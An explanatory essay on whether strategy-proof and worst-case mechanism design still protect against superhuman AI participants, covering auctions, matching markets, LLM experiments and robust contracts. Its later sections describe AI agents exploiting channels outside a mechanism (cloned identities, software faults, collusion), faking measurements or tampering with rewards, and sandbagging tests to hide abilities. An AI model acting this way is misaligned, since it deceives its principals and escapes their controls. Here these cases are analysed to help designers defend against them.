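# Whether worst-case mechanism design protects against superhuman AI strategists

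## What a mechanism is and what a worst-case guarantee covers

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who want different things and know different things. Auctions, elections and school admissions are typical cases. A mechanism designer starts from the result she wants and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about, whereas most of economics takes the rules of a market as given and asks what people will do under them. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the field from Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 to 1973. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

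Worst-case mechanism design, also called robust mechanism design, is a younger branch of the field. The designer doesn't know what the participants believe or how much they are likely to value the thing on offer, so she looks for rules that work in every case within a stated set. This is attractive when the participants are software. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that AI systems already manage inboxes and place trades for their users, and that later ones may out-think people strategically. Whether a worst-case guarantee would still protect anyone then depends on what it covers.

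### Rules, messages and values

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome and payments. The designer chooses the rules, and the operator runs the mechanism. These roles can be separate, as when a government writes the rules for a licence sale and hires a firm to conduct it, or combined, as when a website runs its own auctions.

*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) formally defines a mechanism as a pair (M, g). M is the message space, the set of messages each participant can send, and g is the outcome function, which assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The designer publishes both before anyone moves. In a sealed-bid auction, M might contain every sum of money from zero upwards, and g would determine who wins and what each bidder pays. Sending a message in M is the only possible move, so the mechanism doesn't include actions such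 as phoning a rival or registering twice.

Each participant also has a value for each possible outcome. The value is private if the participant knows it exactly and would not revise it after learning what the others know. A collector who wants a painting for her own wall has a private value. An oil company bidding for an oil field does not have one, because a rival's geological survey would change its estimate. In the auctions below, a bidder's payoff is the value of what it gets minus what it pays.

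A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof when reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy.

The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy. To see why, let v be a bidder's value and r the highest bid among its rivals. If the bidder wins, it pays r and gains v − r; if it loses, it gains nothing. Its own bid therefore affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

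Suppose r is below v. A bid of v wins and earns v − r, as does every other winning bid, while a bid below r earns zero. Now suppose r is above v. A bid of v loses and earns zero, and only a bid of r or more could win, at a loss. If r equals v, every bid earns zero. So bidding v is never worse than any alternative, and the bidder doesn't need to know or guess r, or how the rivals arrived at it.

### The VCG auction and the two licences

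The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the idea to several items. Bidders report what each bundle of items is worth to them, and the operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the highest total reported value they could have had without that winner minus the total they get with it.

In a sale of two licences, bidder P values the pair at 10. Its rivals value the pair at 6 in total, and no split of the licences between P and a rival is worth more than 10. If everyone bids truthfully, P wins both licences. The rivals would have had 6 if P were absent and now get nothing, so P pays 6 and gains 4. The rivals pay nothing. How the 6 is divided among the rivals does not affect this calculation.

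If P reports 7 or 100, it still wins and pays 6. If it reports 5, the rivals win and P gives up its gain of 4.

The reason is general. Subtract the VCG payment from a bidder's true value, and its payoff comes out as

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, an agent's payoff is its true value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' total reported value for that allocation, minus the highest total reported value the others could have had without the agent.

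The bidder cannot influence the last term. The operator chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of the bidder's *reported* value and the others' reported value. If the bidder's report is true, that allocation also maximises the part of the payoff the bidder can influence, so no lie can do better. With a single item on sale, the VCG auction is the second-price auction, because the loss the winner causes is the second-highest bidder's value.

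### Wilson's complaint

Neither auction requires the designer to know anything about the bidders, but many mechanisms in the theory do. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example in which the result depends entirely on the seller's knowledge.

A seller has one item and two buyers. The buyers' values for the item are equally likely to be identical or to be two independent draws from the range 0 to 1, and each buyer knows only its own value. The seller asks both buyers to report their values and sells the item to the higher bidder at the price that bidder reported, breaking ties with a coin toss. Ordinarily, no buyer would report truthfully under this rule. But the seller also makes each buyer take a side bet, in which the buyer receives 1 if the two reports match and pays 1 if they differ.

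A truthful buyer breaks even on the bet, because its rival's value matches its own half the time. A buyer who reports a lower value is certain not to match and loses 1, which is more than it could save on the price. So both buyers tell the truth, and on average the seller collects the item's full value to the buyer who values it most. If the values were independent, the seller could do no better than a second-price auction with a minimum price of one half.

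The scheme fails if the chance of a match changes. A buyer who puts that chance at 40 per cent expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and does not take part. If the chance is really 60 per cent, the seller loses an average of 0.2 to each buyer in every sale. Economists usually credit this kind of construction to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, in 1988. Carroll adds that nobody put it forward as a serious prescription. It was used to warn about what the standard assumptions allow.

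Robert Wilson had made the general complaint a year earlier, in a passage that Bergemann and Morris (2012) take as their starting point in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. He wrote that game theory is at its best with trading rules that everyone really does know, and weak where it also treats as common knowledge things like one trader's probability estimate of another's preferences. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Wilson expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". Bergemann and Morris add that designers in practice often prefer simple rules that look worse in theory, because the optimal rules depend on details that nobody running a real sale has.

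### What the worst case ranges over

In 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned Wilson's complaint into a precise question. They asked whether a designer needs dominant strategies to get a good outcome whatever the participants believe about one another, including about each other's beliefs. Dominant strategies are enough, but surprisingly, she can sometimes manage without them, and an example that Carroll adapts from their paper shows how.

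A planner must choose among six outcomes, a, b, c, a′, b′ and c′. Ann is of type X or type Y, and Bob is of type L or type R. If Ann is X, the planner wants a or b when Bob is L, and a′ or b′ when Bob is R. If Ann is Y, the planner wants c when Bob is L and c′ when Bob is R. As X, Ann gets 2 from a or b′, −1 from b or a′, and 0 from c or c′. As Y, she gets 1 from c or c′ and 0 from anything else. As L, Bob gets one point more from a, b or c than from its primed version, and as R he gets one point less.

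A mechanism that only asks Ann and Bob for their types cannot make honesty a dominant strategy for both. To keep Ann honest when she is X, whatever Bob says, the planner must choose a when Bob reports L and b′ when he reports R, since b or a′ would leave her worse off than claiming to be Y. But when Bob is L, he values b′ at 2 and a at only 1, so he will claim to be R if he expects Ann to report X.

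The planner can instead let Ann choose one of the pairs {a, a′}, {b, b′} or {c, c′}, and then let Bob choose from that pair. Bob's choice reveals his type. Suppose Ann is type X and believes Bob is type L with probability p. Then {a, a′} is worth 3p − 1 to her, {b, b′} is worth 2 − 3p, and {c, c′} is worth 0. The first two values add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Whatever she believes, she therefore chooses one of those two pairs, as the planner wanted. If Ann is type Y, she chooses {c, c′}, also as the planner wanted.

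In this example, Ann's best move depends on p, so she does better if she forecasts Bob more accurately, even though the planner gets an acceptable outcome either way. A guarantee for the designer therefore doesn't stop a more skilled strategist from doing better. The scheme also relies on Ann trusting Bob to choose sensibly. If she feared that he would pick b and a′ out of spite or confusion, she might fall back on {c, c′}, and the planner would miss the target.

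Auctions leave less room for this kind of cleverness. The lecture slides *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks, 2026) describe a result by Bergemann and Morris that, under a certain condition, covering every belief participants might hold is equivalent to making truth-telling a best reply to every truthful opponent. Roughly, the outcome must consist of a common part, which the designer's goal fully determines, and separate individual parts, such as payments. Selling items efficiently for money meets this condition. When values are private, truth-telling that is a best reply to every truthful opponent is also a dominant strategy.

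Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely (2007) asked the matching question about revenue. Their seller can estimate the probabilities of the buyers' values, which may be correlated, but doesn't know what the buyers believe about each other. She judges each auction by its expected revenue under the beliefs that are worst for her. Under a regularity condition on the value distribution, no auction beats the best dominant-strategy auction by this measure. Chung and Ely proved this by constructing beliefs under which no other auction earns more. Without the condition, the result can fail, and then some auction with side bets earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction whatever the buyers believe. Brooks notes that the result can also fail if the designer may assume that all beliefs derive from one shared starting estimate. Zhang and Zhou's *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) traces the result to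 a broader pattern. The designer loses nothing by ignoring the part of participants' information she cannot estimate when participants who differ only in that part are all tempted by the same lie and have varied enough preferences.

The worst case can also range over the distribution of values itself. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, write the seller's problem as

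sup over mechanisms M of inf over distributions F of Revenue(M, F).

The maxmin criterion judges each mechanism by its revenue under the distribution of bidders' values that hurts it most, and picks the mechanism whose worst result is highest. The guarantee depends on which distributions the seller considers possible. If she considers them all possible, the worst case is that nobody wants the item, and every mechanism guarantees zero. Bachrach and colleagues assume she knows one statistic. If she knows the average second-highest value, the plain second-price auction is the best possible choice, because truthful bidders make the price equal to the second-highest value and expected revenue therefore equals the known average under every distribution she considers possible. If she knows only the average highest value, she should add a minimum price and draw it at random. A predictable minimum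 price does badly when values bunch just below it, and randomising spreads the risk. Economists still disagree about whether a designer should plan for the worst case.

The remaining dimension is depth of reasoning. Some people look one step ahead in a game and others five, and a designer may not know which kind she faces. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) handles this with a procedure that starts with every message in the message space and removes each one that would not be a participant's best choice, whatever she believed about the others. It then repeats this step on the messages that are left, round after round. A mechanism is robustly efficient if whatever messages survive lead to an efficient allocation.

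These guarantees assume that participants do a minimum of reasoning. A participant who stops after one round may send a message that a later round would have removed, and the guarantee doesn't cover that message. Ann's retreat to {c, c′} is a failure of the same sort. Extremely deep reasoners fit the assumption better than people do. Carroll describes a less demanding approach that assumes only that nobody plays a strategy when another is never worse and sometimes better. Tilman Börgers showed in 1991 that, under this assumption, approval voting among three candidates with suitable tie-breaking always gives a result that no other result would improve on for everyone.

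### The guarantee, with its quantifiers

For a strategy-proof mechanism the guarantee can be written in one line. Fix the list of participants, the message space M and the outcome function g. Let tᵢ be the truthful message of participant i when its value is vᵢ, and let uᵢ be its payoff. Then

uᵢ(g(tᵢ, m₋ᵢ), vᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), vᵢ)

for every participant i, every true value vᵢ, every alternative message mᵢ in Mᵢ, and every combination m₋ᵢ of messages that the others could send from their own message spaces. Novikov gives the same inequality for the case in which the messages are reports of preferences.

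Beliefs do not appear in the condition because it holds for all of them. A belief assigns a probability to each combination m₋ᵢ. The truthful message does at least as well as any other message against every combination, so it also does at least as well on any weighted average, however accurate the weights are and however much reasoning about others' reasoning produced them.

| The guarantee holds for every | The guarantee takes as fixed |
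|---|---|
| true value a participant might have | that the value is private, and that payoff is value minus payment |
| message the participant might send instead of the truth | the message space |
| combination of messages from the others | who the others are, and that their messages do not react to this participant's message |
| belief about the others, and about their beliefs | the outcome function, and that the operator applies it as written |

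The inequality doesn't cover rivals' reactions, because it compares two messages from one participant against the *same* m₋ᵢ. Suppose a rival in a second-price auction could read a bidder's sealed bid and then bid a cent less. A truthful bidder would then pay almost its full value and would do better to bid low. The rival's bid is legal, but the guarantee fails because that bid depends on information the model assumes the rival doesn't have.

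Reading the sealed bid is an example of an omitted channel, a way of affecting the outcome, or one's profit from it, that the designer's model does not contain. Carroll notes that the usual approach tacitly assumes that participants interact only through the mechanism. Every entry in the right-hand column of the table is an assumption of that kind, and the "for every" in the guarantee does not cover a participant that can break one of them. Some results cover designers who don't know every possible action, but they need a different set-up and provide a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness.

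### What makes a strategist superhuman

"Superhuman strategist" has no settled definition. Bergemann and colleagues come closest to one when they say that future systems may think strategically beyond the human level, so they build a model that includes every hierarchy of beliefs AI agents could hold about one another. They offer it as a benchmark because nobody knows whether present systems have such beliefs. Separately, they treat an agent's feasible actions as unknown to the designer.

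A participant may be superhuman in one or both of two ways. It may choose better among known moves, by forecasting rivals more accurately, calculating further ahead, or comparing more bids in less time. It may also find moves that others miss. The inequality fully covers the first, since it holds for every message and every belief.

A new move does not by itself threaten a worst-case guarantee. A VCG auction with thirty licences has more than a billion bundles, and a clever system might submit a pattern of bids that no human bidder has ever tried, but the proof still covers that pattern because it is in the message space. Using a second identity or exploiting a fault in the software that ranks the bids is outside the message space, so the proof does not cover it. A system could be very good at finding faults in auction software even if it bids no better than an experienced trader.

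## Why strategic skill gives no advantage when truth-telling is dominant

A superhuman planner whose only action in the two-licence sale is to bid can't do better than it would by reporting its true value, even if it has modelled every rival and knows what they will report. The proof is short, but it needs five premises, most of which the usual set-up leaves unstated.

### The argument from five premises

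1. A participant's only moves are the messages in the message space.
2. Each participant is one party, and it chooses its message independently of the others.
3. Its payoff is the one in the model.
4. The interaction happens once and affects nothing afterwards.
5. The operator follows the published rules.

Messages are the only moves, so all of the participant's planning ends in the choice of one message, mᵢ. The parties choose independently, so its choice does not affect the others' messages, m₋ᵢ. Because the operator follows the rules, the outcome is g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ). The participant's entire gain is uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), vᵢ), since there is no later round in which a loss now could bring a benefit. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the truthful message maximizes this gain for every m₋ᵢ.

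Since this holds for each m₋ᵢ, it also holds on average, so more computing power or deeper reasoning can't change the conclusion.

Perfect information doesn't help either. If bidder P could read its rivals' report of 6 before bidding, it would still gain at most 4, the same as a novice with the same value would gain by bidding truthfully.

Skill still helps a bidder work out what the licences are worth, since a bidder that misjudges its own value will bid the wrong amount. The private-value assumption excludes this problem.

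### Why more capable participants suit the designer

With most rules, the designer has to guess how participants will reason, and AI systems make the guessing harder. A strategy-proof mechanism removes the need to guess. Bergemann and colleagues note that the behaviour of AI systems emerges from training and that nobody chose it directly. They are encouraged that auctioneers raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how the human brain produces choices.

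The theory assumes that participants will find and play a dominant strategy when they have one. People often don't, but more capable AI systems should do so more reliably. When the best move depends on outguessing others, however, progress in AI widens the gap between strong and weak participants.

Strategic skill can matter in school admissions when truth-telling is not a dominant strategy. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, every pupil applies to her first choice, and each school immediately gives its places to the applicants highest on its priority list. Rejected pupils then apply to their second choices, but only for the places that remain. A pupil rejected by a popular school may therefore find her second choice full, even if she had priority there. She would have done better to list her second choice first, but to know that she had to foresee the rejection.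 Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez pointed out in 2008 that honest families lose out to strategic ones under this rule.

Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, schools instead accept pupils provisionally, and a later applicant with higher priority can displace one accepted earlier. Applying to her first choice therefore doesn't hurt a pupil's chances at her second, and ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for her.

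Human subjects only partly recognise this. According to *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), experiments since 2006 have consistently found much less manipulation under deferred acceptance than under the Boston mechanism. Even so, the share of subjects reporting truthfully under deferred acceptance has ranged from about 30 to 70 per cent.

### Language models in matching markets

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran similar experiments with two large language models (LLMs), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each market, five applicants competed for five places, and a model acting for each applicant submitted one ranking. The applicants were job seekers, pupils or parents looking for a nursery. They tested each of these three settings with five sets of preferences and ran every combination 100 times. They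 showed each model everyone's preferences and priorities, because this makes a profitable lie easiest to find.

Besides the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance, they tested random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in random order, and top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities. They also tested efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which gives applicants better matches than the ordinary version but is not strategy-proof.

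| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Truthful reports, language models | Truthful reports, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini, generally higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
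| Boston | no | far lower than under the other rules | widespread manipulation |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because Hoshino and colleagues took the instructions and both sets of preferences from a human experiment. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

Under the Boston mechanism, models that misreported usually got a place at least as good as the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lies often backfired. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted that the models would exploit this rule more than people do, but the models exploited it less. That may not last, because lies that help exist under this rule and a better planner could find them.

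Deferred acceptance also achieved its designer's goal of a stable matching at least 86 per cent of the time in every setting. A matching is stable when no applicant and institution would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. When the models instead negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, at most 60 per cent of matchings were stable in any setting.

Making truth-telling dominant doesn't guarantee that a model will tell the truth, which weakens the case for protection. Gemini misreported more often under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which isn't. Truth-telling was also about four percentage points lower in the job market than in the two school settings, although only the names of the roles differed.

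The paper's sample prompt for deferred acceptance also contains the extra step that belongs to the efficiency-adjusted rule. The two rules produced significantly different results, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the experiment, but it leaves some doubt about the 95 per cent figure.

GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none", so the results don't show how honest or manipulative it would be with reasoning turned on. The models also named mechanisms and dominant strategies that the prompts had not mentioned. The theory was evidently in their training text, so some of their honesty may be recall, which wouldn't help them with a newly invented mechanism.

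In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that four weaker models misbid in second-price auctions, while more capable ones already bid close to truthfully, which also fits the idea that capability helps. But neither experiment tested the five premises. Hoshino and colleagues' applicants could submit only one ranking, once, to a program that applied the rules exactly.

### Where no such mechanism exists

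For many tasks, no useful strategy-proof mechanism exists, even if all five premises hold. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the best-known result of this kind. It covers rules that choose one of three or more options, each of which can win, without using payments or chance. If participants may rank the options in any order, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite always wins.

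A committee of five chooses the option with the most votes, and the chair settles ties alphabetically. Two members prefer A, then B, then C. Two prefer B, then A, then C. The fifth prefers C, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie on two votes and A wins. If the fifth member votes for B instead, B wins and she gets her second choice rather than her last.

But if she expected A's two supporters to vote for C, she should vote for C too, and C would win. Her best vote depends on a forecast, so a better forecaster has an advantage. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, no redesign short of a dictatorship removes this kind of advantage in every situation.

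The theorem does not apply to the VCG auction because the auction uses payments and relies on the assumption that every bidder would rather pay less. It does not apply to deferred acceptance because a pupil cares only about her own school, which limits the preferences she can have over whole matchings.

Even then, it protects only one side. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is strategy-proof for both sides. Suppose applicant 1 prefers company X and applicant 2 prefers company Y, while X prefers 2 and Y prefers 1. With honest reports, both applicants get their favourites. If X falsely claims that it would never hire applicant 1, then 1 applies to Y, Y drops 2, and X gets 2, the applicant it prefers. In Hoshino and colleagues' tests of the five rules, the institutions submitted no reports, so no model could try this kind of lie.

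Dominant strategies are also rarer when a participant's value depends on what others know. Suppose two oil companies survey a field and get readings s₁ and s₂. The field is worth s₁ + ½s₂ to the first company and s₂ + ½s₁ to the second. The seller asks each company for its reading, gives the field to the one that reports the higher number, and charges the winner 1½ times the other company's report.

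If the readings are 10 and 4 and both companies report honestly, the first company gets a field worth 12 for 6. Against an honest rival, its gain from winning is always s₁ − s₂, so it wants to win exactly when its reading is higher, and honesty is its best reply. But if the rival reports 9 instead of 4, the first company pays 13.5 for a field still worth 12, and it would have done better to report a low number and lose. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, and the company needs to judge whether its rival is lying.

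Economists call the weaker property ex post incentive compatibility: honesty is a best reply to honest rivals, whatever those rivals know. In *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation*, Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) showed that even this is often impossible to achieve. When each participant holds at least two separate pieces of information relevant to everyone's values, then apart from exceptional cases, the only rules without randomness that have the property always choose the same option, whatever anyone reports.

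Roughly, this is because a participant's payment may depend on the others' reports and the option chosen, but its own report can affect the payment only by changing that option. Where the rule switches between two options, every participant must therefore be indifferent between them after payments. If a single number describes each participant's private information, the designer can often set payments that achieve this. With two or more numbers, the switching point generally can't meet all the conditions required. Private values avoid the problem, which is why the VCG auction can handle many licences at once. Sushil Bikhchandani showed in the same year that some useful rules also work when each participant cares only about the goods it receives. The problem remains for shared decisions, such as two firms' choice of a common technical standard.

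Without dominant strategies, the designer must again consider how participants will behave. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* that participants who affect one another rarely all have dominant strategies. Their method trains a policy to do well against the worst of a set of plausible responses. The set contains the joint patterns of play in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Finding the worst pattern is computationally intractable in general, but the paper proves that a good approximation is feasible in a class called smooth games.

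They also widen the set to include participants who miss small gains. In a simulated economy, the tax policy they trained this way raised welfare by up to 15 per cent, even with kinds of taxpayers that were absent from training. This is also a worst-case method, but the designer must now decide which responses are plausible. A strategist whose behaviour falls outside her set can defeat the mechanism using only the messages it allows.

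### The premises under pressure

Where a strategy-proof mechanism does exist, the five premises carry the whole argument, and AI systems put pressure on each of them.

AI agents can usually do more than send messages, since, as Bergemann and colleagues note, they write and run code. An owner can also easily copy its software and enter the same auction under several names, so bidders that appear separate may be one party.

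The modelled payoff leaves out rivalry outside the auction. P's competitors could report 9 instead of 6 and raise P's bill by 3 at no cost to themselves, if they correctly predict that P values the licences at more than 9. Most markets repeat, and bidders who expect to meet again can reward one another for bidding less. An operator who earns a commission on the price has a reason to invent a bid just below the winner's, and in a sealed-bid auction the bidders may have no way to notice.

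## Guarantees against actions the designer does not know about

One branch of worst-case theory drops the assumption that participants can only send messages. The designer knows some of the actions a participant can take and looks for rules that work whatever other actions the participant may have.

The setting is the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the designer) hires an agent (the participant) to do a job, can't see how the agent does it, and has to decide what to pay for the result. A company with travelling salespeople is in this position. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that a supervising AI model is in the same position when it hands out subtasks to other models, because it receives their answers without the information and reasoning behind them.

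### Paying for results when the methods are unknown

In Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the job produces a nonnegative output y, which is worth y to the principal. An action is a pair (F, c), where F gives the probability of each level of output and c is the agent's cost in money or effort. The model includes nothing else about the action, not even what the agent physically does.

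The agent knows the full set A of actions it can take. The principal knows only a subset, A₀, and has no probabilities for what else A might contain.

1. The principal offers a contract w, which fixes the pay w(y) for every level of output. Pay can't be negative.
2. The agent chooses the action in A with the highest expected pay minus cost.
3. The output appears, and the principal keeps y − w(y).

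She judges a contract by her expected profit under the worst set A that contains A₀:

V(w) = inf over A ⊇ A₀ of E[y − w(y)].

In an example from Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, the principal knows that the agent can produce an expected output of 90 at a cost of 10, and she offers it one third of whatever it produces. The known action would leave the agent 30 − 10 = 20 after costs, so it will not choose any action that leaves it less. Since costs are never negative, its expected pay must also be at least 20. The principal keeps twice as much as she pays, so she expects at least 40.

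The argument works for any action the agent might discover. If α is the agent's share and U₀ is the most it can expect to gain from the known actions, the principal's guaranteed profit is

(1 − α)/α × U₀.

The principal may still lose if the agent finds an action she doesn't know about. Suppose it finds a free action that produces slightly more than 60. The agent will prefer this to the known action, because its third of the output is slightly more than 20 and there is no cost to subtract. The principal's profit falls from 60 to just over 40, but no unknown action can push it below 40. If the agent finds an action that earns it 200, she gets at least 400.

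A larger share makes the known action more attractive to the agent but leaves less for the principal. A half share guarantees her 35 and a quarter share 37.5. The best share is one third. In general, for a known action with expected output Y and cost c, the best share is √(c/Y), and it guarantees (√Y − √c)².

### Why a share beats a bonus

Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose, for example, that the known action produces either 60 or 120 with equal probability. The principal could pay a bonus of 30 whenever output reaches 60. The agent would still gain 20 from the known action, and the principal would still make 60 on average.

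Suppose there is also a free action that produces 60 slightly more than two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers it because its expected pay is slightly more than 20. The principal's expected profit drops to about 20, half of what the one-third share guarantees. The bonus is the same for 60 as for 120, so the agent has no reason to aim for 120.

Carroll's proof turns any contract like this into a linear one that is at least as good. On a graph of pay against output, each possible action is a point showing its expected output and expected pay. Because these are averages, every point lies in the region formed by joining the points on the pay schedule with straight lines. The agent rejects any action with expected pay below 20. Of the remaining points, the worst for the principal has an expected output of 40 and expected pay of 20.

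A straight line passes through that point and never falls below the pay schedule. Here, the line sets pay at half of output. If the principal adopts it as her new contract, the agent never gets less than under the bonus, so its gain from the known action can't fall, and here it rises from 20 to 35. The principal's profit now always equals the agent's pay, so she is sure of at least 35. Choosing the best share, one third, raises the guarantee to 40. Where the line starts above zero, she also removes the fixed payment. Removing it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

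The theorem depends on the principal being unsure whether A₀ contains every action. If she were certain that it did, a contract tailored to those actions would usually do better. The result still holds if she allows for only one unknown action, provided it could be any pair (F, c).

It also depends on the rule that pay can't be negative. Without that rule, she could let the agent keep all the output in exchange for a fixed fee of 80, which is the whole surplus from the known action.

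Choosing a contract at random improves the guarantee, but offering a menu of contracts does not. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the best linear contract gives the agent a positive share, the principal can guarantee herself strictly more by choosing at random among several linear contracts. This works only if the agent's set of actions does not depend on which contract is drawn. An AI system that searches for new actions after seeing its contract could find the one that is worst for the principal under that contract, and the advantage would disappear.

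### The sharecropper

Leonid Hurwicz, whose papers founded mechanism design, worked on a related problem much earlier. In *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1978), a landlord pays a worker according to the harvest without knowing how productive the worker is or how much he dislikes effort. Carroll says this seems to be the earliest model of its kind.

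Suppose producing y costs the worker ay², and the landlord doesn't know a. A worker who keeps a share k produces k/(2a), which leaves the landlord with k(1 − k)/(2a). This is largest at k = ½, whatever a is. But a may be so large that hardly any profit is possible, so the landlord can't guarantee himself a fixed sum. Hurwicz and Shapiro instead compared his profit with what he could have earned if he had known a. An equal split always gives him half of that, 1/(8a) out of a possible 1/(4a). No other pay schedule, even one with sudden jumps, guarantees a higher fraction.

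The landlord is uncertain about the worker's costs. Carroll's principal is also uncertain about which actions exist, which is closer to the problem an inventive machine poses.

### Unknown actions that defeat the contract

Carroll's guarantee covers every unknown action that a pair (F, c) fully describes, but an action can be harmful in ways the pair leaves out.

The most serious case is a false measurement. In the model, y is both what the principal wants and what she pays for. Suppose a sales agent on a one-third share finds a free way to make the records show 120 when it has sold nothing. It collects 40, more than the 20 it would gain from real work, and the principal loses 40. The guarantee fails because her profit is no longer twice the agent's pay. Her loss grows with the amount the agent can fake. This is a practical worry with AI systems, and Bergemann and colleagues cite work in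 which language models tampered with their own rewards.

The agent may also profit in ways other than its pay. Carroll warns that the model is unsuitable if the agent might steal all the output, but it can handle smaller private benefits if the principal knows an upper limit on them. Suppose some unknown action might bring the agent a private benefit of up to 30. Because the agent may forgo that benefit by taking the known action, the effect is the same as raising the known action's cost from 10 to 40. The best share rises to two thirds, and the guarantee falls to 10. Once the possible private benefit reaches 80, no contract guarantees any profit.

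Damage works in a similar way if the principal can measure it and subtract it from output. Carroll notes that if output can go below zero, the contract should pay a share of the amount by which output exceeds its lowest possible level. If damage can reach 70, the principal should add 70 to output and pay a quarter of the total. An agent that produces nothing and breaks nothing then collects 17.5, and the principal is guaranteed only 20. If damage can reach 160 or more, no incentive she offers can guarantee her a profit. These figures follow from Carroll's formula for the best share.

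| What an unknown action might do, besides producing output at a cost | Best contract | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | one third of output | 40 |
| bring the agent up to 30 on the side | two thirds of output | 10 |
| bring the agent 80 or more on the side | none | none |
| cause up to 70 of measured damage | a quarter of (output + 70) | 20 |
| cause 160 or more of measured damage | none | none |

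Harm to outsiders does not affect the principal's guarantee, so the theorem gives outsiders no protection. Suppose the agent can make 150 in sales at no cost by deceiving customers, who lose 500. The agent earns 50, the principal makes 100, and neither has a reason to stop. A law that made the principal pay for the harm would turn it into damage of the kind in the table, as long as somebody detected and measured it. The principal would still need to know in advance how large the damage could be.

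The effect of extra identities depends on the contract. Under a linear contract for individual output, an agent gains nothing by splitting its work between two names, because a third of 40 plus a third of 50 is a third of 90. Carroll reports that Tianjiao Dai and Juuso Toikka extended his result to teams in 2017 and found that the best contracts pay each member a share of the team's total output. Under such a contract, an agent can gain by using extra names. If five members get a tenth each, the principal keeps half, but if one of them signs up under four more names, the principal keeps only a tenth.

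The guarantee also requires the principal to be right about the known actions. If the agent can't produce 90 at a cost of 10, she can't count on 40. If it can do far more than she thinks, her guarantee still holds, but she could have guaranteed herself more. With an AI system, she has to learn from tests what the system can do, and the system may have a reason to do badly on them.

### Agents that can hide their abilities

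Bergemann and colleagues model a designer who doesn't know an AI agent's preferences, which actions it can carry out, or how good its information is. The agent knows all three, which together make up its type. It can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

The agent first makes a report, which stands for anything the designer can observe before deployment, such as a test score. The mechanism then recommends a plan of action and sets a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity serves as a ban. Finally, the agent receives its private information and acts.

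The designer could use many kinds of tests and dialogues in the first step, but a *revelation principle* means she does not have to compare them all. If a mechanism with one round of communication achieves a result in equilibrium, so does one that asks the agent for its type, recommends an action, and gives the agent no reason to lie or disobey. This new mechanism sends the message that an agent of the reported type would have sent in the original, then recommends the action that agent would have taken.

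A lie in the new mechanism is then equivalent to a move the agent could already have made in the old one, where it did not benefit the agent. This step relies on the one-sided structure of abilities, because an agent that can pass for a weaker one must be able to send every message the weaker one could. The designer also has to rule out an agent combining a lie with disobedience, such as pretending to be harmless and then doing something dangerous.

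The main application is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Suppose the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1 that only the AI system observes, and the system prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. A system of capability c can't take any action above c, and the designer can forbid actions above some cap. If she knew b and c, she would set the cap at 1 − b or c, whichever is lower.

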